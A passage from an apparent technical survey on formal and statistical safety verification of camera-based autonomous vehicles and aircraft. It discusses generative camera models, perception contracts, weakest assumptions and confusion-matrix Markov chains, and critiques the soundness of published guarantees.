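L₁ is a more serious problem. Each pixel in these images is either on or off, so an arbitrarily small camera movement can flip a whole pixel. The theorem assumes a finite L₁, but no finite L₁ can bound that rate of change, so the 433.7 mm is not a proved bound for this renderer. It looks possible to repair the proof by limiting how many pixels can flip between neighbouring grid poses and adding a term for them, much as Santa Cruz and colleagues already do for noise.

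Their tests could not have exposed the problem, because they drew the test poses from the same grid that had determined ε. They report that the errors at all 500,000 simulated poses fell within the bound.

The approach is still attractive in practice because the network always produced an answer, and its orientation error never exceeded 12 degrees. On the same sign, four standard geometric solvers were more accurate than the network in the typical case, with median errors of 4 to 11 mm, but they produced no usable answer for 14% to 30% of poses, and their worst orientation errors ranged from 66 to 82 degrees.

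| Work | What g describes | What the theorem covers | Comparison with a real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | One flat target of known size | A set of poses for each image | True pose in the set for all 138 images |
| Habeeb and colleagues | A fixed scene of coloured triangles | The whole loop, including a network | None |
| Estornell and colleagues | Flat parts that turn and shift | The whole loop, including a network | None |
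| Santa Cruz and colleagues | One flat target of known size | The largest error of a trained network, if L₁ exists | Corners within about 3 pixels; pose errors shown for 12 of 1,320 frames |

In their survey, Mitra and colleagues classify earlier geometric methods of this kind as assuming a deterministic environment. In the notation of the perception loop, these methods fix most of e or cover it with a noise budget. A scene described by polygons doesn't include weather, so to model changing light, clouds or tyre marks, researchers have mostly turned to models trained on images.

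### Generators that replace the camera

TaxiNet was an early test case for this too. Sydney Katz and her colleagues, whose *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* supplied the steering law given earlier, replaced the wing camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is trained using two competing networks, where one generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from the training images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes this training in detail. The training images came from the X-Plane flight simulator and were reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator took in the aircraft's position and heading error, plus two random numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that accounted for all other variation in the images.

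An image of 128 pixels has 128 numbers that could vary, and most combinations do not look like any real scene. Katz and colleagues avoided this problem by connecting the generator's output to the perception network's input, which made one larger network with only four inputs: the two true errors and the two random numbers. Standard tools can bound the estimates of such a network. The researchers made this easier by training a smaller generator to imitate the original, and then checked the loop over a grid of 128 by 128 starting cells.

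The resulting theorem covers every picture the generator can produce, but it is hard to say which pictures those are. A random input of 0.8 might correspond to a cloudy afternoon, a position further down the runway, or a mixture that no camera would record.

Akinwande and colleagues address this with a *stochastic world model*. A world model is a network that learns to predict what an agent will observe. Theirs generates the view from a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The colour version takes as input the car's distance and speed, along with the sun's altitude in place of random numbers.

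The distance and speed go through a layer that produces a coarse grid of 4 by 4 squares, and three further layers double the resolution until the picture is 32 by 32 pixels. The sun's altitude z enters near the end, where the model changes each layer of features h to

(1 + γ(z)) h + β(z).

In this formula γ and β are linear functions with one output for each channel, and γ is not the concretization function. Each channel gets the same multiplication and addition across the whole picture, so the sun mostly affects brightness and colour while the car's state determines the layout. A verifier can easily bound every operation. The model probably handles shadows less well, since it can fade a shadow in or out more easily than lengthen one.

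The researchers trained the model on pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator, with the sun anywhere from the horizon to directly overhead. The model has 28,591 parameters, and training took about half a minute.

They compared the generators on simulated frames that their own models had not trained on, using two measures. Root mean square error (RMSE) is an average difference in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, that gives extra weight to large differences. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns and equals 1 when two pictures are identical.

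| Task | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models did better everywhere, with far fewer parameters, but the braking comparison gave them an advantage. The GANs came from earlier work by Cai and colleagues, who did not publish their training pictures, so some of the difference may come from the data. The colour world model also received the sun's true altitude for each frame, whereas the researchers left the GANs' random numbers at the middle of their range.

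### What the verifier resolved

The braking task covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, which Akinwande and colleagues divide into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first simulate thousands of runs and look for a collision. If they find none, they compute limits on the states the car could reach, split the cell where the limits are too loose, and work backwards from the collision states to find the states that could lead to them. If a cell is verified, a car starting there always stops in time, whatever pictures the generator produces.

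| Generator and method | Verified | Collision found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, method of Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, method of Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, method of Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The car in this benchmark can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. In nearly a third of the space, a collision is unavoidable even with perfect perception and full braking from the start. The new method therefore verified almost every cell of the grey version in which the car could have stopped.

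Nearly all of the unresolved colour cells were ones the researchers had not yet analysed. They had also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one that is easier to verify. The simpler network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 m on test frames, compared with 0.17 m for a network of the original kind and size.

The proof allows the sun's altitude to take a new value at every step, twenty times a second. The sun can't really move from the horizon to overhead between two frames, but including such jumps doesn't make the proof unsound. As in program analysis, the model can include behaviour that never occurs, provided it also includes all the behaviour that does occur.

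### Why a small average error is not enough

By that standard, the colour world model leaves out real frames. For a given distance, speed and sun altitude, it produces only one picture, which differs from the simulator's by 0.118 on average. Varying the sun's altitude gives a range of pictures, but a real frame has 3,072 colour values and will almost never match one of them exactly, so the claim that the generated pictures include the real ones is false if taken literally.

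The safety proof can still hold when generated images differ from real ones, because the car reacts to the perception network's estimate and not to the image itself. The proof holds if the controller's reaction to each real frame lies within the range of its reactions to generated frames. Average image error is a poor measure of whether this condition is met.

Suppose a generator reproduces a 32-by-32 frame perfectly, except that it paints over a distant ten-pixel obstacle, with each of those pixels as wrong as possible. The error for that frame is √(10/1,024), or 0.099, which is lower than the world model's average of 0.118 even though the only object that mattered is missing. A generator that made every pixel 0.15 too bright would have a larger error but might not change the estimated distance.

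Averaging over frames can hide other failures. If we pool the pixels of all 2,487 test frames, an RMSE of 0.118 could come from 34 completely wrong frames and 2,453 almost perfect ones. At 20 frames a second, 34 frames in a row last 1.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 51 m.

Such errors could well occur in a row. The generator always produces the same image for the same state and altitude, so any mistake it makes at 20 m will recur whenever the car is 20 m away. Each time, the verifier would approve the car's behaviour based on the wrong image.

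Akinwande and colleagues also compared the distances that a perception network estimates from real and generated frames, which is closer to what the proof needs. They plotted the median and the middle half of the estimates, but the frames that could invalidate the proof would have estimates in the other half.

### The regress

A critic could object that this work only moves the original gap, because someone must now prove that the second network, which stands in for the camera, is faithful to it. That proof would have to show that for every state s and all conditions e in scope, some setting z of the generator G gives G(s, z) = g(s, e), or something close enough. This statement still contains the unknown g, and training a third network to check the second would not remove it.

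Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces. Their case has a further gap, because the generator imitates a simulator, which in turn imitates a road.

The objection also applies to written geometry, because nobody can prove that a lens obeys the pinhole equations. But the assumptions of written geometry are a few numbers with units. A tape measure gives the width of the markings, and a standard calibration gives the focal length. When Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their renderer with photographs, the corners of the sign were at most about 3 pixels out at full resolution. An engineer can put such a measurement back into the proof. If the width of the runway markings in the image could be wrong by three pixels instead of one, the distance range would widen from 882–918 m to 849–957 m, and the conclusion would be sound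 again. Optics also explains why a camera that passes this check at ten distances should pass it at the distances in between.

The best defense of learned generators is that physically meaningful inputs bring them closer to this position. Anyone can calculate the sun's altitude from the time and place. A test driver could record frames with the sun at 10 degrees and compare the car's estimates on them with its estimates on frames generated for the same altitude. If they disagreed, the designers could retrain the generator or allow the car to drive only when the sun is higher. With a GAN, an engineer could still search for random numbers that reproduce a given photograph, but if the search failed, the engineer would not learn which conditions to avoid.

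This reply is right about the conditions that the generator has inputs for, but it does not help with the rest. The braking model has no input for rain, a dirty lens or an obstacle of a different shape, so it could pass a test at every altitude of the sun on dry roads and still be wrong on a wet one. The engineers at Thule left out the moon even though they had a good theory of radar. Designers who choose a generator's inputs also have to list the conditions that matter, but without a comparable theory to help them recognize an omission.

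In Jackson's terms, the generator is part of E, the description of the world that the proof takes as given. The lift's E was also unproved, so the regress alone is no reason to reject a proof. But some versions of E are much harder to check than others. For the lift, E was two sentences about a sensor and a motor, and for the runway it is a width, a focal length and a claim about edges. For the braking car, E includes 28,591 fitted parameters, and no engineer can inspect one and say whether it is true. Engineers can only test the pictures, or skip them and make an assumption about how wrong the estimates can be.

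## Contracts that assume bounded perception errors

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that reasoning about safety requires only a bound on the perception error, not a model of the whole path from scene to estimate. A proof that uses such a bound assumes soundness as a hypothesis. The designers have to state that hypothesis explicitly, so anyone can ask what supports it.

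The simplest assumption is that every estimate lies within some fixed distance of the truth. According to Mitra and colleagues, fixed bounds work when the surroundings hardly change but become too restrictive as conditions vary. A bound that has to hold in both fog and sunshine is wide, and the controller may be unable to handle errors that large on some parts of the road. A *perception contract* is a relation between true and estimated states that keeps the whole system safe if perception always satisfies it. It is more flexible than a fixed bound because it can allow large errors where they do no harm.

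### A worked example

Let y be a car's offset from the centre of its lane, in metres. At each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimated offset, so the next offset is y − 0.5ŷ. The car must keep |y| ≤ 1. If d = ŷ − y is the perception error, the next offset equals (y − d)/2, which is between −1 and 1 exactly when

|y − d| ≤ 2.

This inequality is the contract.

| True offset y | Tolerable errors d | Tolerable estimates ŷ |
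|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 to 1 | −4 to 0 |
| 0 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 4 |

At y = 1, the network can overestimate the offset by up to 3 m, because the car then crosses the lane only as far as y = −1, which is still allowed. If the network underestimates by more than 1 m, the estimate has the wrong sign and the controller steers the car out of the lane. A single bound for every position would have to be |d| ≤ 1, which is only half the range the contract allows at each position.

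The tolerable error also depends on the task. If the car must never end a step further from the centre than it started, the contract becomes |y − d| ≤ 2|y|. At y = 0 this requires zero error, which no real network can achieve.

The contract also depends on the model of the car's motion. A network that always outputs 0 satisfies the original contract, because the car in this model doesn't drift unless it steers. If wind can push the car sideways by up to 0.2 m at each step, the contract tightens to |y − d| ≤ 1.6, and the constant output violates it at the edge of the lane.

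A contract amounts to soundness relative to a task. Let γ(ŷ) be the set of all true offsets at which the controller's response to ŷ keeps the car within its limits. An estimate of 2 moves the car by 1 m, which is safe exactly when the true offset is between 0 and 1, so γ(2) is that interval, even though it doesn't contain 2. The network is sound for this γ if and only if it obeys the contract. The task determines the tolerance, so nobody has to pick one such as half a metre.

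The same idea applies to categories. Someone has to decide what a car must stop for, but if that includes both pedestrians and cyclists, confusing the two does no harm, and there is no need to classify a woman pushing a bicycle as one or the other.

In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested error bounds that vary with the system's state. On the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, their bounds gave tighter safety guarantees than earlier bounds that varied with time.

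### The main theorem

Astorga and colleagues proved the general theorem for perception contracts. It uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as |y| ≤ 1 in the example. The theorem has four premises.

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| With perfect perception, the controller and a model of the environment preserve an invariant that implies safety. | Proof, by standard methods |
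| The model simulates the real environment. | Physics and tests |
| Whenever the invariant holds and an estimate obeys the contract, the controller's response to that estimate preserves the invariant. | A solver's check |
| In every situation the real system can reach, the network's estimate obeys the contract. | Tests on sampled images |

The conclusion is that the real system, with its camera and network, is always safe.

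The proof shows, by induction over the steps of a run, that the model always has a state that matches the real one. Two states match when the quantities the controller needs have the same true values in both and the invariant holds. The simulation premise provides a match at the start. Suppose the states match at some step. The network's estimate obeys the contract, so the controller's response preserves the invariant. The real environment then moves, and the model can make a corresponding move that also preserves the invariant, so the states match again.

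Astorga and colleagues used an optimiser that approximates trigonometric functions, so it sometimes returned counterexamples that the contract already excluded. When it found only such counterexamples, they accepted the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof. A more exact solver could fix this weakness.

No solver can check the last premise, because it is about the real camera, but its meaning is clear. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, explains why. If the proof treated the camera and the network as separate components, the camera would pass an image to the network. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can take about 10^362,000 values, and nobody can define the right output for each. If the proof treats them as one component, that component takes in a position and produces an estimate of it, so it is clear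 what a correct output would be.

### Learning a contract from images

A trained network's errors are irregular, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write a good contract by hand, so they search for one automatically. They run the network on images with known true positions and keep the pairs of true and estimated values for which the controller's response would preserve the invariant. The contract must include all of these pairs and exclude every pair for which the response would break the invariant.

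A learning algorithm and a solver take turns. Suppose that in the example the sampled errors are never below −0.4. The algorithm has no harmful pairs yet, so it first proposes a contract that allows any error. The solver finds a harmful pair that this contract allows, such as y = 1 and d = −3, which would put the car at 2. The algorithm then moves the lower limit to −1.7, halfway between −3 and −0.4. The solver finds y = 1 and d = −1.5, and the algorithm moves the limit to −0.95. No error between −0.95 and zero can take the car out of its lane, so the lower limit is final. The same procedure sets the upper limit.

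The contracts learned for real controllers are less regular. One covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing towards it. It limits errors that would make the controller steer back too weakly, but not errors in the other direction. An estimate that puts the car far to the left makes the controller turn hard right, but the controller caps the steering angle at about 35 degrees and the car travels only about 14 cm before the next estimate.

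Astorga and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lane-tracking vehicle, using 24,144 pairs from three types of road in two kinds of light. They divided the vehicle's positions and headings into 40 regions. At first they required the vehicle never to get further from being centred and aligned. The network broke this requirement on some training images in 18 regions, including some in the middle of the lane, where a tiny error can put the vehicle on the wrong side of the line. When they relaxed the requirement near the centre, the number of regions with violations fell to 10. With the most expressive form of contract and a range of speeds, the search succeeded in all 40 regions.

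In those 10 regions, however, the contract could include only the harmless images. When the vehicle is near the edge of its lane and pointing outwards, the network often fails and the controller drives it off the road. The theorem's last premise is therefore false for a vehicle in that position, no matter how good the contract is.

The researchers also collected new pairs from 800 simulated drives and checked whether the contracts sorted them correctly into harmless and harmful. With the relaxed requirement, the contracts were right for 99.9% of pairs in regions where every training image had been harmless, and for 80% to 89% in the other regions. These figures measure how well the contracts recognise harmful estimates, not how often the network avoids them. A harmful estimate counts as a success if the contract excludes it.

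### Allowing for a network's bias

Hsieh and colleagues had earlier developed a simpler contract, the safe approximate abstraction. For each region, they fit a linear formula to data to predict the network's average estimate from the true value, which captures any consistent bias. They then draw the largest circle around that average that contains no harmful estimate, so the safety requirement determines the radius.

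Suppose the example car's network gives an average estimate of 0.9y for offsets y between 0.5 and 1. At y = 1, estimates from 0 to 4 are safe, so the radius around 0.9 can be at most 0.9. At y = 0.5 the radius could be 1.45, but a single radius for the whole region has to be safe at every offset, so it can't exceed 0.9. If we split the region at 0.75, the radius for the lower half can rise to 1.175, so the contract allows more of the network's estimates.

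Hsieh and colleagues saw the same effect on the lane-tracking vehicle. As they increased the number of regions from 40 to 160, more of the network's estimates fell inside the circles. But almost none did near the centre of the lane, because Hsieh and colleagues also required that the vehicle never become less centred and aligned. Replacing this requirement with a fixed limit on the combined position and heading error removed the low scores at the centre. Scores stayed low when the vehicle was near the edge and pointing outwards, which suggests that those low scores come from the network rather than an unreasonable requirement.

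They also added the contract to the controller's C code and verified the two together with a program-analysis tool. This guards against discrepancies between the equations in the proof and the program on the vehicle.

The researchers warn against treating the share of estimates inside the circles as the probability that the vehicle is safe. Even if 90% of estimates satisfy the contract, a vehicle that takes ten pictures a second gets about one estimate a second that violates it. The theorem then no longer applies, although the estimate may do no harm.

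Astorga and colleagues compared the two methods. In regions where every training image was harmless, the learned contracts included nearly all of the harmless pairs, while the circles included 95% on average and 64% in the worst region. The circles took about 5 seconds per region to compute, and the learned contracts took more than 90.

### Shrinking the permitted conditions

Sometimes no useful contract covers all the conditions the designers intended. A network that perceives a runway accurately at noon may fail when the sun is low, and a contract loose enough to cover both cases may allow a crash. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) address this in *Refining Perception Contracts* by removing conditions until the proof succeeds.

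Their main example is a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that get smaller as it approaches the runway. The researchers varied the brightness of the surroundings from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1 is normal, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway from about −6 to 34 degrees.

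The method first samples positions and lighting conditions and fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the network's estimates. It then computes every path the aircraft could take if each estimate could have any value the contract allows. If some of those paths leave the boxes, the method divides the starting positions into smaller groups, discards the lighting conditions with the largest errors and fits a new contract. It stops when every path stays in the boxes, or when it finds starting positions from which every path leaves them.

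Whether the method kept a lighting condition depended on brightness and sun angle together. It removed most settings with brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed some settings with nearly normal brightness and the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, because glare hid the key points. At the same sun angles, the system worked when brightness was between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. A designer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could easily have missed this.

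Li and colleagues also applied the method to a drone that flies through a series of gates, with varying fog and light.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Share of estimates the contract had to contain | 90% | 70% |
| Share it contained in the sampled data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe runs in permitted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

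The method therefore seems to separate safe conditions from dangerous ones well. It can also show that a requirement is too demanding for the conditions it must cover. When Li and colleagues allowed a wider range of starting positions for the aircraft, including heights of 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m, the method returned a set of positions and lighting conditions as a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from that set violated the requirement.

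The proof for the permitted conditions still assumes that the aircraft's estimates always obey the contract, but 7.6% of the sampled estimates did not. In one of the 30 safe landings, the aircraft left an area that it could not have left if that assumption had held, though it stayed inside the required boxes. The good record is useful evidence about the aircraft, but the theorem does not explain it. Part of the explanation may be that good estimates soon made up for the bad ones.

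### Starting from the requirement

The methods above fit a contract to a particular network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives one without examining the network. It first allows perception to output any estimate, then forbids only those that lead to an accident.

The result is the *weakest assumption*, which permits all harmless behavior. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a perception system satisfies it exactly when the whole system is safe. Satisfying a learned contract also guarantees safety, but a network that violates the contract may still be safe. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that a weakest assumption exists for any component with finitely many states, and that an algorithm can construct it.

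To get a finite model of TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into left, middle and right bands, with the middle band extending 2.7 m either side of the centre line, and the heading into left, roughly straight and right. This gives nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left, so the network has to give one of those three. One of them wrongly puts the aircraft in the middle band, but this error is harmless.

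If the aircraft is in the right band but pointing straight ahead, six estimates are acceptable. One is "left band, pointing right", which gets both the side and the heading wrong. The controller responds to that estimate by going straight, so the two mistakes cancel out. An ordinary accuracy test would count the estimate as a bad error.

These rules for single images are stricter than the weakest assumption, which covers whole sequences of estimates and can allow an early mistake if later estimates compensate for it. The method also works with finer divisions, taking 82 seconds on a laptop with 101 bands and 303 possible estimates. But all these results apply to a simplified aircraft that moves between bands in fixed steps, so someone still has to show that the real aircraft behaves like it.

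As Mitra and colleagues describe it, an earlier proposal, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), finds groups of inputs on which a network behaves predictably and proves properties of its outputs for those inputs. A contract built from these proven properties may not be enough to keep the vehicle safe, whereas the weakest assumption is enough to keep the modelled vehicle safe, but nobody can prove that the network satisfies it.

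### Assuming that errors change gradually

Another way to bound the error is to test the network at sampled positions and assume that the error changes gradually between them, much as Santa Cruz and colleagues did with their grid of poses. If the measured error never exceeds ε, the error changes by at most S for each metre the car moves, and every position is within r metres of a sample, then the error is at most

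ε + S r

everywhere.

In the example, the car stays in its lane if the perception error is at most 1 m everywhere. If the measured errors are at most 0.3 m, the samples are 20 cm apart and S is 2, the error bound is 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 m, and the proof succeeds. If S is 10, the bound is 1.3 m and the proof fails, but sampling every 10 cm would reduce the bound to 0.8 m.

Dean, Matni, Recht and Ye (2020) used a smoothness assumption in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* to design controllers with proved guarantees. Their analysis is for linear systems, so, as Miao and colleagues point out, they had to use a simplified model of the vehicle.

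S is hard to determine. Engineers can estimate it from their samples, but samples 20 cm apart cannot rule out a large error in a 5 cm gap between them. The output of some perception systems also jumps suddenly, and no finite S can account for a jump. In one image from Astorga and colleagues, the lane detector detected only two lanes on a three-lane road and placed the vehicle in the wrong lane. The estimated position can jump at the point where a detector switches between a two-lane and a three-lane reading.

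Smoothness is even harder to apply to the conditions e, because the distance between two positions can be measured in metres, but there is no obvious distance between a dry road and a wet one. Measurements on dry roads therefore imply nothing about wet ones unless someone defines such a distance and finds evidence that errors change gradually along it.

Light is easier because it has a natural scale. Li and colleagues assume that as they narrow the lighting conditions towards a normal setting, the contract narrows towards the network's actual estimates in that setting. They need this assumption to prove that their search always ends. The contracts they compared after zero, three and six rounds did get narrower.

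### Whether a contract only renames the gap

A sceptic could say that these contracts bring us no closer to a soundness proof, because they replace one claim that nobody can prove, that the network is sound, with another, that it satisfies its contract. If the researchers fitted the contract to the network's own estimates, we should expect most of those estimates to satisfy it.

The sceptic is right that the theorem's last premise still depends on the unknown g, but that premise is now a precise condition on a few numbers that engineers can measure. On a test track with accurate position sensors, they can compare each estimate with the true position and check whether the pair satisfies the contract. They could not check a claim about every picture a road might produce in this way.

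Testing against a contract can also reveal errors that watching whether the car stays in its lane would miss. When the lane detector mistook three lanes for two, the invariant still held at low speed but failed at higher speeds, so a slow test drive would have looked like a success. Checking the estimate against the contract exposes the mistake even on the slow drive, because the contract has to keep the vehicle safe at every speed in the model.

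A contract also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. In the driving simulations of Miao and colleagues, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios when it had perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used the real networks, so the failures came from perception. Where their correction did not help, they found from the logs that the true state had been outside the set that the contract allowed for the network's estimate. On new data, the true state was inside the set 91.2% of the time. Designers can use these results to see which assumption failed and how often, which is what Ladkin wanted from a specification of the form "P, or the hardware is faulty".

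The complaint about fitting applies to some methods more than others. Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the weakest assumption from the safety requirement, so it can't be biased in the network's favor. Li and colleagues fitted their contract to data, but then checked it on new simulated landings, where 98.6% of the estimates satisfied it. That is a higher share than in the original sample, probably because the positions an aircraft passes through while landing are easier than randomly sampled ones.

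A more serious weakness is that all these figures come from simulators. The lane-tracking vehicle was tested on only three types of road in two kinds of light, and the sun in the aircraft landing tests was a simulated spotlight. The contracts could still be correct for real vehicles, because they depend on the controller and the motion, not on the images. But the simulated percentages do not show whether a real camera and network would satisfy them.

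## Statistical soundness and how much data it needs

Proofs based on perception contracts require every estimate to obey the contract. In other methods, researchers assume the network will sometimes be wrong, measure how often each error occurs, and calculate how likely the errors are to cause an accident.

### Counting errors in a table

A *confusion matrix* is a table that counts how often a classifier gave each label to each true category. In their 2023 case study of TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues built one from 11,108 images supplied by their industrial partner. They divided the aircraft's heading into three ranges, one of which, "straight", covers headings within about 12 degrees of the centre line.

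| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count in the table by its row total gives an estimated probability. The aircraft was pointing right in 1,972 images and the network recognised this in 1,017 of them, so the probability of a correct answer is estimated at 0.516. The researchers made a similar table for the aircraft's position, using five bands 3.2 m wide. Overall, the network chose the correct heading for 70% of the images and the correct band for 62%.

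The analysis replaces the camera and the network with these tables, which give the probability of each estimate for each true state. It therefore doesn't have to define an image, and the tables stay small however large the network is.

The tables also keep information that a classical γ would lose. The network sometimes output "left" for aircraft pointing in each of the three directions, so a sound γ("left") has to contain all three and gives the controller no information. The table records that the network output "left" 96% of the time when the aircraft pointed left and 11% of the time when it pointed right.

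### From the table to the edge of the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues combined the tables with simple rules for steering and motion to make a Markov chain.

If the aircraft starts in the middle band, pointing straight, the published tables and rules give it a probability of 0.61 of going straight on, 0.27 of turning right and 0.12 of turning left. A right turn puts it in the next band, pointing right. It should then steer back, but it has a 0.20 probability of carrying straight on into the outermost band. From there it has a 0.17 probability of carrying straight on again and leaving the taxiway. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 0.9% chance of leaving on the right within three steps.

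The same calculation for the left side gives about 0.006%. The risks differ mainly because the network recognises 96% of left headings but only 52% of right ones. A designer could not have inferred this imbalance from the overall accuracy of 70%.

For longer runs, a program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all such sequences. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one called PRISM, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

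The answer's accuracy depends on the probabilities, which are estimated from a finite sample. None of the 2,101 left-pointing aircraft in the table received the label "right", so the Markov chain assigns that error a probability of zero. But the count is also compatible with a true rate of 0.14%, as calculated below. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a confidence interval cannot prove an event impossible, even if the event never occurs in a large sample.

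Păsăreanu and colleagues list eight images in their appendix in which the network confused the two sides of the centre line, four in each direction. This contradicts their statement that the network does not confuse the sides, which they support by citing the zeros in their tables.

They also tried to calculate confidence intervals for the probability of an accident. The software could handle no more than four steps within two hours, and only after they had removed every error with a count of zero. In one three-step case they could compare results with and without those errors, and the difference was very small. We should expect this for so short a run, because an error with a probability of 0.1% per step hardly matters in three steps, though it will probably happen at least once in a thousand steps.

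### Statistically sound abstractions

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build the uncertainty into the abstraction by replacing each probability with a *Clopper–Pearson interval*. This interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time if the trials are independent and share that rate. It runs from about 0.49 to 0.54 for the 1,017 correct answers out of 1,972, and would run from 0.27 to 0.73 for 10 out of 20.

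The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, which represents every system whose probabilities lie within the intervals. Because the abstraction discards the aircraft's exact position within a grid cell, the model includes a move to every cell the aircraft could reach from at least one point in its current cell.

Classical soundness would require the real system to be among those the model represents. An abstraction is *statistically sound* with confidence c if

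Pr(the abstract model contains the real system's behaviour) ≥ c,

where the probability is over the draw of the data. The data are random, but the real system is not. Once someone has built the model, it either contains the real system or does not, and nobody knows which. A confidence of 95% means that the method would succeed for at least 95% of the datasets it might have received.

A model checker then finds the lowest probability of a safe run, q, that any system within the intervals could have. If the abstraction is statistically sound, then

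Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (the run is safe) ≥ q ] ≥ c.

The probabilities c and q are not interchangeable. More data can raise c or narrow the intervals, but if the network is bad, more data will only show with more certainty that q is low.

Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a wall. They divided its surroundings into 576 cells and collected 200 estimates in each. The model checker computed a success probability of at least 0.69 from the starting point farthest from the target.

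This bound may be far below the true probability. In a related test, the lower bound was 0.58, but the agent succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs. The gap arises because the intervals and cells allow many combinations that never occur, which makes it the statistical version of a false alarm. The bound also depends heavily on cell size. In one comparison, halving the cells' width raised it from 0.036 to 0.9998.

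They also applied the method to the mountain car, with a network that estimates the car's position from noisy images. For the two starting states they report, the probability of reaching the goal is at least 0.9991. In both states, the car is already moving fast towards the goal and needs only a few more steps.

The published algorithm does not justify the stated 95% confidence for the whole model, because it divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the possible estimates within a cell but not among the cells. If each of the 576 cells had exactly a 5% chance of a wrong interval, about 29 would be wrong on average. The real number would probably be lower, since Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than they need to be. Dividing the 5% among the cells as well would justify the stated confidence, but it would widen the intervals and lower q.

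### Moving to a new environment

The guarantee so far covers only the environment where the data were collected, so Peper and colleagues add a test for a new environment. They collect new estimates there and calculate how strongly these support the belief that the new environment's probabilities lie within the old intervals.

For each cell, they first treat every distribution of estimates as equally plausible. They update this belief with the new counts, draw many distributions from the updated belief, and record the share b that fits inside the intervals. The full guarantee is then "with belief b, the new environment fits a model in which a run is safe with probability at least q".

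In four datasets from an unchanged environment, b was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the researchers had added a constant error to the estimates, b was 0.0000 every time. The agent's success rate in those ten ranged from 50.5% down to 2.5%. The test therefore detected all ten of these large changes. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not tell whether those environments fell outside the model.

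The reported b is also the median over all cells, so almost half of them could fit badly without lowering it much. If TaxiNet failed in a new environment only near the edge of the taxiway, where errors are most dangerous, the median might not change. Peper and colleagues preferred the median to the lowest value because cells with little new data give very low values whether or not anything has changed. The median is therefore reasonable for detecting a change, but a proof of the guarantee needs the lowest value.

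### Differences within a cell

A grid creates another problem, because a network's accuracy can vary inside a single cell. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, illustrate this with a car that brakes when it detects an obstacle. In their synthetic example, the probability of detection at a distance of x metres is

1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

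The true probability is 62% at 30 m and 38% at 40 m. A single cell covering 30 to 40 m averages about 50%. With enough data, the confidence interval narrows around 50% and excludes the true probability at both ends of the cell.

Cleaveland and colleagues therefore widen each interval. They fit an S-shaped curve to all the data, measure how much it changes across the cell, and extend the interval by that amount in both directions. Here the curve changes by about 24 percentage points, so an interval around 50% becomes roughly 26% to 74%, which contains every true value in the cell. They also divide the permitted chance of error among the cells, so their stated confidence applies to the whole model.

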